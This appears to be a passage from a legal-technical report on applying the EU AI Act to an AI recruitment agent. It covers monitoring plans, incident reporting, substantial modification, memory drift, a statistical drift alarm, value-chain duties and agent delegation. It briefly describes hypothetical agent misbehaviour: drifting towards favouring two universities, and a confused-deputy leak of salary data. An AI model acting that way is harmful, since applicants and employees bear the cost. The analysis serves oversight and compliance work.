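A recruiter who reviews rejections one at a time would probably not notice that the agent was gradually starting to favour graduates of two universities. Someone has to compare its decisions over several months to see this. Someone also has to judge whether the agent has changed so much that the assessment made before the sale no longer covers it. For a recruitment system, the AI Act leaves both tasks mainly to the provider.

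### The provider's monitoring plan

Article 72 requires providers to monitor their high-risk systems after release, in proportion to the technology and its risks. According to Springlex's *Post-market monitoring by providers* (2024), an unofficial copy of the article, they must "actively and systematically" collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's lifetime to check whether it still complies. Where relevant, they must also analyse how it interacts with other AI systems, such as a background-check service that uses AI.

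The provider's monitoring plan is part of the technical file. The Act originally required the Commission to issue a binding template for the plan by 2 February 2026, and Future of Life Institute's *Chapter IX* still shows that wording. The July 2026 amendment replaced the binding template with guidance and a voluntary template. According to Recital 41 in the text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, this change lets providers tailor monitoring to their own organisation. It also gives them more freedom to decide which problems to look for.

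A plan for the recruitment agent might include:

- a weekly copy of the agent's memory, tool settings and rules
- monthly invitation rates for all applicants and for particular groups
- a monthly run of the same 500 test applications, to see whether the outcomes have changed
- a search of the log after each justified complaint, to find similar cases

The provider needs the employer's help with much of this, because the employer holds most of the data on real applicants. Article 72 mentions data that deployers "may" provide, so a careful provider would have the contract require the employer to supply the monthly figures.

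### The employer's duty to monitor and suspend use

Article 26(5) requires deployers to monitor the system on the basis of its instructions for use and, where relevant, to pass information to the provider. If the instructions set no alarm thresholds, deployers have little to monitor the system against.

The employer must do more if it has reason to think that the agent, even when used as instructed, may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights beyond what is reasonable and acceptable. It must then inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority without undue delay, and suspend use of the system. Suppose the employer discovers that the identity check accepts every background report that lacks a date of birth. Turning off background checks might remove the danger, but Article 26(5) requires the employer to suspend "that system" and doesn't mention switching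 off only part of it.

If the employer suspends the agent, recruiters must assess applications by hand. If each one takes ten minutes, the usual 150 applications a day take 25 hours, or the work of about three people. An employer without a plan for covering that work will be reluctant to conclude that the agent presents a risk.

### Reporting serious incidents

Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents to the market surveillance authority of the member state where they occurred. A serious incident is an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; or a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights. The provider must report as soon as it establishes that its system caused the incident or is reasonably likely to have caused it. Future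 of Life Institute's *Article 73* lists the deadlines, which run from when the provider or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware of the incident.

| Incident | Latest report |
|---|---|
| Most serious incidents, including breaches of fundamental rights | 15 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Widespread infringement, or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |

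The provider can send an incomplete report first and complete it later. If one company, or companies in the same group, developed both the agent and its underlying model, the report normally goes to the EU's AI Office instead.

Deployers must tell the provider immediately if they identify a serious incident. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025), the most detailed guidance on this, interprets "immediately" as within 24 hours. If the provider doesn't answer within another 24 hours, the deployer takes over the duty to report.

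The provider must then investigate, but until it has informed the authorities, it may not alter the system in a way that could affect later findings about the cause. Under the draft, such alterations include changes to software, configuration and log files. An agent with a memory also changes while it runs. If the recruitment agent keeps working during the investigation, its new notes on hires may alter the ranking that investigators want to reproduce. The provider should therefore copy the memory before doing anything else.

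Sources disagree about when these duties begin. The Future of Life Institute's copy of Article 73 gives 2 August 2026, and Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems* gives the same date for AI in regulated products. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, gives 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in products. Latvijas Banka's dates make more sense in practice because the amendment postponed the rules that make a system high-risk, although it did not expressly postpone Articles 72 and 73.

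### Harm that builds up over many small actions

The European Commission published its draft guidance on serious AI incidents on 26 September 2025, after the legal deadline of 2 August, and took comments until 7 November (*Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025). Latvijas Banka still lists it as a draft. The draft contains no rule on harm that accumulates through many small actions, though several passages are relevant.

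The European Commission describes reporting as an early-warning system that should help authorities find harmful patterns. The Commission also counts indirect harm, for example when a recruitment system discards well-qualified candidates because of their gender or ethnicity and the employer considers only the rest. But breaches of fundamental rights are reportable only if they "significantly interfere with Charter-protected rights on a large scale". The Commission adds this restriction, which isn't in the Act's definition, because authorities might otherwise receive many reports that require no action.

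On this reading, the rejection of applicant 1187 alone is probably not reportable, even though it was serious for the applicant. A misclassification can count as a malfunction, but one mistaken identity is not large-scale. If the agent excluded nearly everyone over 50, the provider would probably have to report it. It is much less clear whether the provider would have to report an agent that invites seven or eight fewer people from some group each month, because no single month looks large-scale even though about 90 people lose an interview over a year.

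The draft doesn't specify how to add such cases together or when the 15 days would start. A footnote quotes a definition by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) under which a "series of events" can be an incident, and the Commission wants to align with the OECD where possible. This supports counting the 90 lost interviews as one incident. But a provider that never adds them up may never become aware of the incident, so the deadline in Article 73 is useful only if the monitoring under Article 72 detects such patterns.

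### What counts as a substantial modification

Monitoring may reveal that the agent has changed, and some changes require a new conformity assessment. Under Article 3(23), a change made after release is a substantial modification if it meets two conditions:

- The provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial conformity assessment.
- It affects compliance with the requirements for high-risk systems, or it modifies the intended purpose for which the provider assessed the system.

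The idea comes from older product law. Nannini and colleagues summarise the test for software updates in the Commission's Blue Guide, a non-binding handbook on EU product rules (current edition 2022). An update creates a new product if all three of these conditions hold: it changes the product's original functions, type or performance in a way that the initial risk assessment did not anticipate; it changes the nature of the hazard or increases the risk; and someone makes the modified product available or puts it into service.

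The AI Act's test and the Blue Guide's can give different results, in which case the Act prevails. An unplanned update that makes the agent more accurate might "affect" compliance under Article 3(23) of the Act, but it wouldn't meet the Blue Guide's test because it wouldn't increase the risk. The Blue Guide's test also requires a new release, whereas Article 43(4) of the Act requires a new assessment after a substantial modification even if the system stays with its current deployer.

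The Commission planned to issue guidelines on substantial modification in 2026, according to the European Office of Cyprus' *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*. A Portuguese government page, *Secondary Legislation / Implementing Acts*, lists the guidelines without a date. Until they appear, providers have to apply the definition of substantial modification themselves.

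### Five changes to the recruitment agent

| Change | Substantial under Article 3(23)? | New product under the Blue Guide? |
|---|---|---|
| New tool that reads applicants' social media | Almost certainly | Almost certainly |
| New model version from the supplier | Probably not if planned and tested; otherwise probably | Only if unanticipated and riskier |
| Edited prompt | Depends on its effect | Depends on its effect |
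| Memory accumulated over six months | Unclear | Probably not |
| Staff use the agent to choose people for redundancy | Probably not | No |

Access to social media gives the agent information on applicants' religion, health and families that the provider never tested it with, so the provider has to repeat its risk analysis and assessment. A tool that only reserves a meeting room may not affect compliance, so the provider can't use the number of tools to decide whether to reassess the system.

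A new model version can change every ranking. The provider can plan for this by specifying in the first technical file which tests a new version must pass. The agent uses a fixed version, and the supplier gives 60 days' notice before withdrawing it. The provider can use that time to run the tests and, if necessary, a new assessment.

The size of a change is a poor guide to its effect, as prompt edits show. Correcting the spelling in 20 sentences will probably have no effect, but replacing "ignore gaps in employment" with "prefer continuous employment" changes only a few words and could disadvantage parents and people who have been ill. The provider should therefore run the whole-run tests after every edit, even those that look harmless.

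Changes that come from an agent's memory are harder to classify. The provider planned for the agent to keep notes on past hires and described them in the technical file, but it did not necessarily foresee that after six months the notes would favour two universities. It is sensible to treat a change as foreseen only if its effects stay within the range that the provider tested. Otherwise, a provider could argue that planning the memory covers everything that follows from it, even an agent that learned to reject all women. The Blue Guide offers little help here because the provider has issued no update or new release.

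When recruiters use the agent to choose staff for redundancy, the software stays the same. The intended purpose doesn't change either, because the provider's documents exclude this use. So Article 3(23) probably doesn't apply, although the use is dangerous and breaches the instructions. It could apply if the provider learned of the practice and started to mention it in sales presentations.

### Foreseen adaptation, continued learning and drift

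Nannini and colleagues sort changes in an agent's behaviour into three categories, with different consequences for each.

Adaptation doesn't count as substantial modification if the provider foresaw it, tested it, assessed its risks and described it in the technical file. Examples are choosing a tool from a documented list, learning from text within one session, and looking up documents.

Continued learning means the system updates the model itself, for instance by adjusting its parameters after each hire. Any resulting change in behaviour may be a substantial modification unless the provider foresaw and tested such updates in the conformity assessment.

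Drift covers changes that nobody planned. An agent may find new ways to combine its tools, extend its work beyond the documented uses, or build up a memory that alters how it behaves. Nannini and colleagues cite research by Rath on systems with several agents, which found that drift is measurable but doesn't progress at a steady rate. Drift that has been slow so far may therefore speed up.

The recruitment agent doesn't clearly belong to any of these categories. Its model is fixed, so it isn't learning in the narrow sense. Looking up notes resembles looking up documents, which would be foreseen adaptation, but a memory that lasts from one task to the next is also one of the paper's examples of drift. The important question is whether the provider has tested how the notes affect the ranking and keeps checking.

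To make this possible, Nannini and colleagues recommend saving versions of everything that can influence the agent while it runs, including its tools, memory and rules. Suppose the provider runs 500 test applications twice with the January memory, and nine outcomes differ between the two runs. It then runs them with the June memory, and 40 outcomes differ from the first January run. Ordinary variation accounts for about nine of these, so the change in memory very probably caused the rest. Without the saved January memory, the provider couldn't distinguish the effect of the change from ordinary variation.

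### Whether an agent with untraceable drift can be sold

Nannini and colleagues conclude that a high-risk agent cannot lawfully go on the EU market if its drift is untraceable. A provider must show that its system meets the requirements on accuracy, robustness, logging and human oversight, and must keep checking this after the sale. They argue that a provider cannot show that the agent meets any of these requirements if it cannot detect when the agent leaves the range of behaviour it assessed.

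The argument is sound in principle, but no article of the Act mentions drift, so the conclusion depends on how much certainty "appropriate" accuracy and "effective" oversight require. A provider could argue that limits outside the model keep the risk acceptable even if the ranking changes unnoticed. This might be convincing for an agent that only books meeting rooms, but not for one that rejects people, because a cap on daily rejections doesn't show which people it has begun to reject.

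Nannini and colleagues wrote in April 2026 that the requirements were already binding, but for recruitment systems they now start in December 2027. Adding notes to its memory probably doesn't change an agent's design, so an agent lawfully on the market before then could come to behave very differently and still be exempt, unless a public authority uses it.

Nor will anyone necessarily stop the sale after that date, because the provider assesses its own recruitment system.

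In practice, it is hard to decide which agents have untraceable drift. Nannini and colleagues think that providers can't yet obtain adequate methods for evaluating drift in systems with several agents. If that were true of every agent, their conclusion would rule out nearly all high-risk ones. But the recruitment agent's drift is traceable if its provider designs for that from the start, because the agent has one job and few possible outcomes, and the provider can replay old applications with old memories. The conclusion would be much harder to avoid for a general assistant that works with hundreds of websites, remembers everything and also screens job applicants.

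### A drift alarm

The provider can monitor real decisions by counting invitations. Suppose the agent normally invites 20% of the 3,000 monthly applicants, or 600 people. The number will vary by chance, and the standard error measures how much:

√(0.20 × 0.80 ÷ 3,000) ≈ 0.0073, or 0.73 percentage points

A common rule is to raise an alarm if the rate moves more than three standard errors from normal. Here that is about 2.2 points, so the alarm sounds below 17.8% or above 22.2%. If nothing has changed, the alarm will still sound by chance in about one month in 370.

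Suppose 150 of the applicants have foreign degrees and the agent normally invites 20% of them too. The same formula gives a standard error of about 3.3 points, so the alarm sounds only if the invitation rate for this group moves by about 9.8 points.

| Applicants counted | Normal range |
|---|---|
| All 3,000 in one month | 17.8% to 22.2% |
| 150 with foreign degrees in one month | 10.2% to 29.8% |
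| 900 with foreign degrees over six months | 16.0% to 24.0% |
| 3,000 with foreign degrees at 20 similar employers in one month | 17.8% to 22.2% |

If the agent stopped inviting anyone with a foreign degree, the overall rate would fall only from 20% to 19%, and the general alarm would not go off. The separate alarm for people with foreign degrees would go off in the first month. But if the rate for this group fell from 20% to 15%, they would get seven or eight fewer invitations a month, and their alarm would have only about a 5% chance of going off in any month. More likely than not, a whole year would pass without an alarm.

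Combining six months of data narrows the range to four points either way, enough to detect this drop about four times out of five. By then the group would have lost about 45 invitations. An alarm set at two standard errors would react faster, but a provider monitoring 20 groups would get nearly one false alarm a month. At three standard errors, it would get one about every year and a half.

A provider with many customers can combine their figures, which gives it a larger sample than any one employer has. If 20 similar employers report their figures, the group has 3,000 members a month and the range is again 2.2 points either way. The provider would still need to compare applicants within each employer, because one may be hiring surgeons and another warehouse staff.

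Monitoring some groups requires data on ethnicity or health. Article 4a, as reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), prohibits the employer from sharing this data, but the employer could count the invitations itself and send the provider only the totals. The article's deletion rule also prevents the employer from keeping the data indefinitely in case the agent drifts again.

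Even a good alarm on invitation rates will miss some serious errors. If mistaken identity caused 14 wrongful rejections a month instead of seven, the overall rate would fall by less than a quarter of a percentage point. To catch such errors, the provider would need a separate count of background reports with missing or conflicting identity details. The alarm can also sound when the agent hasn't changed, for example because a popular vacancy has attracted many unqualified applicants. Replaying the fixed set of test applications helps distinguish a change in applicants from drift in the agent.

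### Whether rules for products miss risks that arise in use

Gardhouse and colleagues think the problem is more fundamental than measurement. They think the Act assumes that providers can define a system's limits when they release it and that its risks stay fairly stable afterwards. They call this approach artifact-centric and say it neglects the setting in which an agent works.

For example, the later version of the office shop run by Claude, which had better tools and a second AI agent as its chief executive, did well at Anthropic and badly in a newsroom. Gardhouse and colleagues describe it as the same system in both places. The people who dealt with it were different, but a definition that requires "a change to an AI system" would not be met. The same problem could arise with the recruitment agent if applicants learned which phrases it rewards and began to copy them into their CVs.

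The Act allows a system to change. Under Article 43(4), changes to a system that continues to learn are not substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical file. The definition in Article 3(23) also excludes other changes that the provider foresaw or planned. The duties to monitor, manage risk and report incidents continue after the sale, whether or not the system has changed.

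Under these rules, the Act doesn't treat an agent as a finished product, at least if the agent is high-risk. But the rules don't fully deal with changes in the agent's setting. If applicants learn to manipulate the agent, the provider must respond under Articles 9 and 72, yet the original conformity assessment remains valid because nobody has modified the system. A provider could close this gap itself by committing in its monitoring plan to repeat the assessment whenever the applicants, vacancies or recruiters' use of the agent differ greatly from those in its tests.

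### Pre-approved change plans in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has more experience with planned changes to AI. In December 2022 Congress authorised it to approve a "predetermined change control plan" together with a medical device. The manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without applying for approval each time. The FDA's guidance for AI software, finalised in December 2024, recommends that a plan describe the intended changes, explain how the manufacturer will develop, test and release them, and assess their benefits and risks.

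For example, the manufacturer of software that detects strokes on brain scans might plan to retrain it with images from new scanners. The plan would specify the test images and the lowest acceptable detection rate. If a retrained version fell below that rate, the manufacturer couldn't release it under the plan. A change outside the plan, such as using the software to look for tumours, could require a new submission.

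The recruitment agent's provider could write a similar plan, with invented thresholds.

| Planned change | Test | Permitted if |
|---|---|---|
| New version of the same supplier's model | 3,000 invented applications | At most 7 wrongful rejections, and none based on another person's report |
| Edited prompt | The same test, plus 500 applications run under two names | The same limits, and at most 9 different outcomes in the name test |
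| New notes in memory | Monthly replay of 500 applications | At most 20 outcomes differ from those with the first memory |
| New tool or new use | None | Never under this plan; requires a new assessment |

If the monthly replay exceeded its limit, the provider would restore an earlier copy of the memory and investigate before letting the agent use new notes again. FDA plans work best for specific changes that a manufacturer can test before release. An agent's memory changes in small steps between tests, so the provider needs to be able to restore an earlier copy as well as set a threshold.

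The main difference from the EU is that the FDA reviews the plan before the device goes on sale and can reject one that is too vague. In the EU, the provider of a recruitment system approves its own plan. It could permit "any model that performs comparably" and then treat almost every replacement as planned. An authority might object later, but by then the agent could have rejected thousands of applicants. The employer can check for such wording before buying the system, because Article 13 requires the provider to describe its planned changes in the instructions for use.

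## Dividing the duties among model maker, agent builder and deployer

An agent builder can plan its own changes, but the model maker, the background-check service and the employer can change the recruitment agent's behaviour too. The AI Act gives some of these companies many duties and others almost none.

### Who owes what

Nannini and colleagues point out that when an agent is built on another company's model, the model and the agent are regulated separately. The model maker is responsible for the model, and the agent builder is responsible for the agent as the provider of a high-risk system.

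| Party | Role under the AI Act | Main duties | What it can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model maker | Provider of a general-purpose AI model | Article 53 and, for the most capable models, Article 55 | The text that the agent sends to the model |
| Agent builder | Provider of a high-risk system | The requirements for high-risk systems, conformity assessment, monitoring after release | Its tests, and the agent's log if it hosts the agent |
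| Background-check service | None, unless its own software is high-risk | A written agreement with the agent builder | The orders it receives and the reports it sends |
| Employer | Deployer | Following the instructions, oversight, monitoring, keeping logs, informing applicants | Applications, outcomes and complaints |

Under Article 26(4), the employer must also ensure that any input data it controls is relevant and sufficiently representative for the agent's purpose. If the employer gives the agent a five-year-old list of job requirements, the resulting bad rankings are largely the employer's fault.

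A company that resells the agent under the builder's name is a distributor. It must check that the agent has its CE marking, declaration of conformity and instructions for use, and it may not sell the agent if it has reason to think the agent breaks the rules.

Real chains are often longer. CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026), a think-tank report, describes them as far more complex and dynamic than the Act's roles. Teichmann's *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (2026) distinguishes model providers, fine-tuners, integrators and deployers. A fine-tuner trains an existing model further, for example on old job applications, so the agent builder may be two companies away from the company that first trained the model.

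### How a deployer or reseller becomes a provider

Article 25, which Osborne Clarke reproduces as amended, gives a company the provider's duties if it does any of the following:

- It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market. A staffing agency that sells the recruitment agent as its own product would do this, although the two companies can agree by contract to divide the obligations differently.
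- It substantially modifies a high-risk system that remains high-risk. The employer would almost certainly do this by connecting the agent to applicants' social media.
- It changes the purpose of a system that was not high-risk so that it becomes high-risk, for example by using an office assistant to sort job applications.

The original provider then stops being the provider of that system, but it must help the new provider. Since July 2026, Article 25 has specified that this help includes technical documentation, information about known limitations and failures, and access for testing. Trade secrets remain protected, so the new provider may get less than it wants.

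The original provider owes no help if it clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. This gives the maker of the office assistant a second reason to exclude recruitment in its documents, because a customer who ignores the exclusion must meet the provider's duties without the maker's help.

The rule on changed purposes covers only systems that were not already high-risk. An employer that uses the office assistant to choose staff for redundancy could become a provider. If it uses the recruitment agent for that purpose, the employees face much the same danger, but the employer probably remains a deployer that has ignored the instructions, because the agent was already high-risk.

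*Article 96*, the European Commission's online copy of the amended provision, requires the Commission to clarify such questions in guidelines on Articles 25 and 26. In January, Interoperable Europe's *Guidelines for implementing the AI Act* (2026) announced that the Commission would develop guidance on many practical questions during the year. The European Office of Cyprus lists separate guidelines on the value chain among those planned, but the Commission does not appear to have published even a draft of these by early December 2026.

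### What the model maker owes

Model makers have had duties since August 2025. The duties of the recruitment agent's builder begin more than two years later. *Article 53 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*, the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of the provision, sets out two kinds of documentation. The maker must keep a technical file on how it trained, tested and evaluated the model, and authorities can request this file. It must also give companies that want to build the model into their own systems documentation that lets them understand what the model can and can't do.

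The article expressly mentions evaluation results only for the file for the authorities. If the model maker has tested whether changing the name on a CV changes how the model ranks it, the agent builder may therefore have to ask for the results or repeat the test.

Article 55 adds duties for makers of models with systemic risk, meaning models whose advanced capabilities could cause large-scale harm across the EU. According to Nannini and colleagues, this category covers models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations and others that the Commission designates. The makers must evaluate these models, including with simulated attacks, and assess and reduce systemic risks. They must also track and report serious incidents and protect the models and their physical infrastructure against attackers.

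The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains how to meet these duties. Signing it is voluntary, and a model maker can choose another way to comply. Gardhouse and colleagues describe its safety chapter, which requires makers of models with systemic risk to examine at least four dangers:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- loss of control over the model
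- cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of people

The code takes autonomy and tool use into account. Makers must test a model in ways that bring out what it can do in practice, including as part of a larger system with tools. For an agent, this means observing long sequences of actions as well as single answers. The code also lists learning new tasks and colluding with other AI systems as possible sources of risk. If the maker finds a risk unacceptable, it must restrict the model or keep it off the market, add safeguards and assess it again.

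None of these tests has to measure whether the model ranks job applicants fairly. The code requires makers to look for systemic risks beyond the four, but such a risk must be specific to the most advanced capabilities. Unfair ranking probably doesn't qualify, since a much weaker model can also discriminate. The agent builder therefore can't treat a model maker's signature on the code as evidence that the model ranks applicants fairly.

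The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), published on 28 October, interprets only the code's Commitment 8, which concerns who manages systemic risk inside the model maker's own company. The maker must assign four responsibilities: risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. The people responsible need enough staff, money, information and computing power, and the company must promote a healthy attitude to risk. The report includes a checklist for assigning the responsibilities and can help an agent builder find out whom to contact at the model maker, but it doesn't settle which company should have prevented a wrongful rejection.

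### Continuous duties without a view of the use

The maker of a model with systemic risk must keep monitoring it after release, but sees little of what the recruitment agent does. The maker may receive a CV and return a score without learning that the agent sent a rejection or that the applicant complained. Its contract may also forbid it to read customers' data. Gardhouse and colleagues add that a model maker can't fully anticipate risks that arise only when someone combines the model with particular tools in a particular workplace.

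The agent builder and the employer, by contrast, can see that the agent marks people down for gaps in employment, but they can't inspect the model to find out why, or keep using the same version once the model maker withdraws it.

In *Governing AI Agents Under the EU AI Act*, a talk about a report by the non-profit The Future Society, Staes-Polet argues that everyone in the chain has some responsibility, but that model makers bear particular responsibility because of their resources and expertise. This makes sense for faults that the model maker can correct once for everyone. Gardhouse and colleagues give the example of a model that reproduces sensitive training data, which its maker can prevent more reliably than hundreds of agent builders can. It makes less sense for a badly designed identity check that the model maker has never seen.

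### Contract terms that narrow the gap

Article 25(4) requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to specify in a written agreement what information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply. The July 2026 amendment added AI models to the supplies covered, which already included tools, services and components. An agreement for the recruitment agent might contain the following terms, in which the time periods are invented.

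| Term | Who promises it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed model version | Model maker | The version in the technical file stays available until 60 days after notice of its withdrawal |
| Notice of changes | Background-check service | 30 days' notice of a new report format, with sample reports |
| Access to logs | Model maker and background-check service | The builder can retrieve the records of any run for 12 months |
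| Help with incidents | All suppliers | A named contact answers within 24 hours and preserves the relevant records |
| Information about use | Employer | It sends monthly figures and forwards suppliers' announcements within two working days |

The periods have to fit the Act's own deadlines. The builder generally has at most 15 days to report a serious incident, so a supplier's answer after 30 days will usually come too late for the first report. Sixty days may also be too short to replace a model if the new version fails the whole-run tests and the builder has to redesign the agent.

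A small builder will find it hard to negotiate such terms with a large model maker, which may offer every customer the same contract. Gardhouse and colleagues cite experience in the United States, where software companies sometimes passed risks on to users who had no practical control over them. The EU's AI Office can publish voluntary model terms, but the sentence that allows this still mentions only tools, services, components and processes. Read literally, the amendment extended the duty to have an agreement to AI models but left them out of the model terms, although builders probably need the most help in negotiating with model makers.

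Suppliers that make tools publicly available under a free and open-source licence don't need an agreement, but makers of general-purpose models need one even if their models are open-source. It is unclear how the requirement would work when an agent builder simply downloads a model, unless the licence itself counts as the agreement.

### When a tool supplier changes its output

Suppose that until 16 June 2028, the background-check service sends its report only after checking the applicant's degree, which it marks "confirmed" or "not confirmed". From that date, it sends reports earlier. If a university hasn't replied yet, the degree field is empty and a new field reads "pending". The agent's software doesn't recognise the new field and drops it. The model receives only the empty degree field, treats the degree as missing and lowers the applicant's score below the cut-off.

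Foreign universities take the longest to reply. About 75 people with foreign degrees apply in the second half of June. The agent would normally invite 15 of them, but now it rejects all 75. The rule that puts an application on hold when a service fails isn't triggered, because the service has delivered a report. The identity check finds nothing wrong either, since every report is about the right person.

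The agent invited 15 of the month's 150 applicants with foreign degrees, all before the change. That is 10.0%, just below the lower alarm limit of 10.2%, so the alarm goes off in early July, after the rejections have gone out.

| Party | What it knew | What it recorded | Duty it broke |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background-check service | An empty field could mean "pending" | The reports and the date of the change | Probably none under the AI Act if its own software isn't high-risk; perhaps its contract |
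| Employer | Its purchasing department had received an email announcing the change | The email, the rejections and the monthly figures | Following the instructions, if they told it to forward such announcements |
| Agent builder | Suppliers sometimes change their formats | The empty fields and the scores before and after each report | Risk management and robustness |
| Model maker | Nothing about the change | At most, the text it received and the scores it returned | Probably none |

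The agent builder bears most of the responsibility. Article 15 requires a robust system to handle outside errors, and a changed format is an ordinary example. The builder could have added a small program that compares every report with the expected format and pauses the application if anything differs. It should also have made sure the service would notify it directly.

That depends on who chose the service. If the builder did, the builder and the service provider needed a written agreement under Article 25(4). If the employer connected an account it already had, the provider could argue that it never supplied the builder with anything. The builder can avoid this dispute by supporting only services whose providers have an agreement with it.

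A very literal reading of Article 25 might even make the service the agent's provider, because the article covers any "other third-party" that substantially modifies a high-risk system. But the service changed its own report, not the agent, and it would be odd to make it responsible for a product it may never have seen. It would help if the promised guidelines ruled this out.

The employer still has to explain the decisions to applicants who ask, even if it broke no duty. The builder's log lets it find and reassess all 15 people without having to reopen every application from the second half of June.

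### Agents that hire other agents

Suppose the recruitment agent hires another company's agent to check foreign degrees, and that agent hires a translation agent. The AI Act assigns duties to companies, not to agents, so the degree-checking company is a supplier to the agent builder and needs a written agreement with the builder. The translation company's role is harder to determine because the builder may not know the company exists.

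If the recruitment agent chooses its helpers from an online catalogue while working, the builder can't negotiate with each helper's supplier in advance. Surapani and colleagues cite a study that found 177,436 tools for agents in public collections, all created between November 2024 and February 2026. A builder that wants to comply will probably have to restrict the agent to a short list of approved helpers and prevent them from using others without permission.

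Researchers and companies are working on ways for agents to identify themselves. An identifier might show which company runs an agent and which version is making a request. Surapani and colleagues stress that knowing an agent's identity doesn't establish that it has permission to act. For example, a university can be sure that a request comes from the degree-checking agent and still not know whether the applicant's prospective employer authorised it.

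The agents also need a record of delegation for that. Surapani and colleagues distinguish five levels: the person who starts the task, the organisation that deploys the agent, the main agent, any agents it calls, and the tools. Authority should shrink as it passes down these levels. For example, the employer might let the recruitment agent read all applications. The degree-checking agent might be allowed to use only one applicant's name, date of birth and degree, for one day, and not to pass this permission on. The university's system could check those limits before answering.

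Without them, a helper may use powers that the person who requested the task doesn't have. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem. A recruiter who isn't allowed to see salary records could ask the recruitment agent to compare candidates with current staff, and the agent might pass the request to a payroll agent that has access to everyone's salary.

A delegation record also has to cover branches that split and rejoin, because several agents may contribute to one score, or two employers may use the same helper at once. The protocols agents use to communicate are still immature in security and identity. The AI Act doesn't expressly require identifiers or delegation records, but a builder may find it hard to keep a useful log without them. Even a perfect record would not have protected the 15 applicants, because the background-check service was authorised to send its reports.

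### Whether existing roles and contracts are enough

Gardhouse and colleagues call the wider difficulty the many-hands problem. Many companies influence what an agent does, but none has a complete view of the risks or full responsibility for them. The AI Act relies on agent builders and deployers to manage risks using information from companies further up the chain, but that information may arrive too late or lack detail. Tool suppliers are the hardest case because they can greatly affect an agent's behaviour but fall outside the Act's main roles. Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that contracts alone will get these suppliers to share enough information.

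The opposing view is that the Act already names a responsible company. Nannini and colleagues describe separate roles for the model and the agent, which leave little doubt about who must assess a recruitment agent. Manufacturers have long been responsible for parts they buy from others. A carmaker can't excuse faulty brakes by saying another company made them, and it uses contracts and inspections to make sure they work.

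The case of the missing degrees supports this view as far as responsibility is concerned. Four companies were involved, but the agent builder had a clear duty to handle unexpected reports and an inexpensive way to do it. But naming a responsible company doesn't give that company the information it needs. The service knew what the empty field meant, the employer knew when the change would happen, and only the builder could change the software. Good contracts would have brought these facts together if the builder knew its suppliers and could persuade them to sign. Those conditions are realistic for an agent with five fixed tools, but much less so for a general assistant that finds new tools and helpers every day.

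Contracts between individual companies also can't reveal a problem that affects many products at once. If 40 recruitment products used the same background-check service and each wrongly rejected 15 people, 600 people would lose an interview, but each builder would see only its own 15. Gardhouse and colleagues suggest that the AI Office or another central body pool the information that companies already have to collect under the Act. Pooling would help only if the small cases reached that body. Under the Commission's draft guidance, a breach of fundamental rights is reportable only if it is large-scale, so each of the 40 builders could conclude that it didn't need to report its 15 rejections.

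## Using the same records under other laws

A company that keeps good files and logs for the AI Act already has most of the facts that other laws require. The laws differ mainly in who must receive these facts, when, and how long the company must or may keep them. Suppose the employer in the example uses the recruitment agent in Madrid, Los Angeles and Seoul. The table compares the rules in those places, and some influential rules elsewhere, as of early December 2026.

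| Rule | Force and date | Risk management | Documentation | Record-keeping | Transparency | Human oversight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU: AI Act | Binding; Article 50 since August 2026, high-risk duties for recruitment from 2 December 2027 | Continuous | Technical file, 10 years | Logs, at least 6 months | Notices, instructions, explanation on request | Power to override and stop |
| EU: GDPR | Binding since May 2018 | Impact assessment if the risk is high | Record of processing activities | No longer than necessary | When collecting data | Limits on solely automated decisions |
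| Colorado: SB 26-189 | Signed; from 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit delays it | No general duty | Developer's information for deployers | 3 years | Before use, and within 30 days of an adverse outcome | Review on request |
| California: privacy regulations | Binding; risk assessments since January 2026, automated decisions from 1 January 2027 | Assessment before processing starts | Assessment report and filings | Assessment, at least 5 years | Before or when collecting data | Opt-out or appeal, with exceptions |
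| California: employment regulations | Binding since 1 October 2025 | No general duty | No separate file | 4 years | No general notice | No general duty |
| California: SB 53 | Binding since January 2026, only for makers of the most powerful models | Published safety framework | Report on each new model | No logs of individual decisions | Publication and incident reports | No duty for hiring |
| US: Fair Credit Reporting Act | Binding; enacted in 1970 | No general duty | Applicant's written permission | No fixed period for employers | Copy of the background report before rejection | No general duty |
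| US: NIST risk framework | Voluntary since January 2023 | Recommended | Recommended | Recommended | Recommended | Recommended |
| South Korea: AI Basic Act | Binding since 22 January 2026 | Plan for high-impact AI | Evidence of safety measures | That evidence, 5 years | Advance notice and labels | Human supervision of high-impact AI |
| China: labelling measures | Binding since 1 September 2025 | No general duty | No separate file | 6 months for content supplied without a visible label | Visible labels and metadata | No general duty |
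| China: personal information law | Binding since November 2021 | Impact assessment | Assessment report | 3 years | Explanation on request | Right to refuse solely automated decisions |
| Singapore: framework for agents | Voluntary since January 2026 | Recommended | Recommended | Recommended | Recommended | Recommended |

### Data protection in Madrid

The GDPR already applies to the Madrid office. Nannini and colleagues note that a recruitment agent triggers Article 22, which gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An employer may still automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract, if a law authorises it, or if the applicant explicitly consents. If the employer relies on a contract or consent, the applicant can demand human intervention, give their own view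 and contest the decision.

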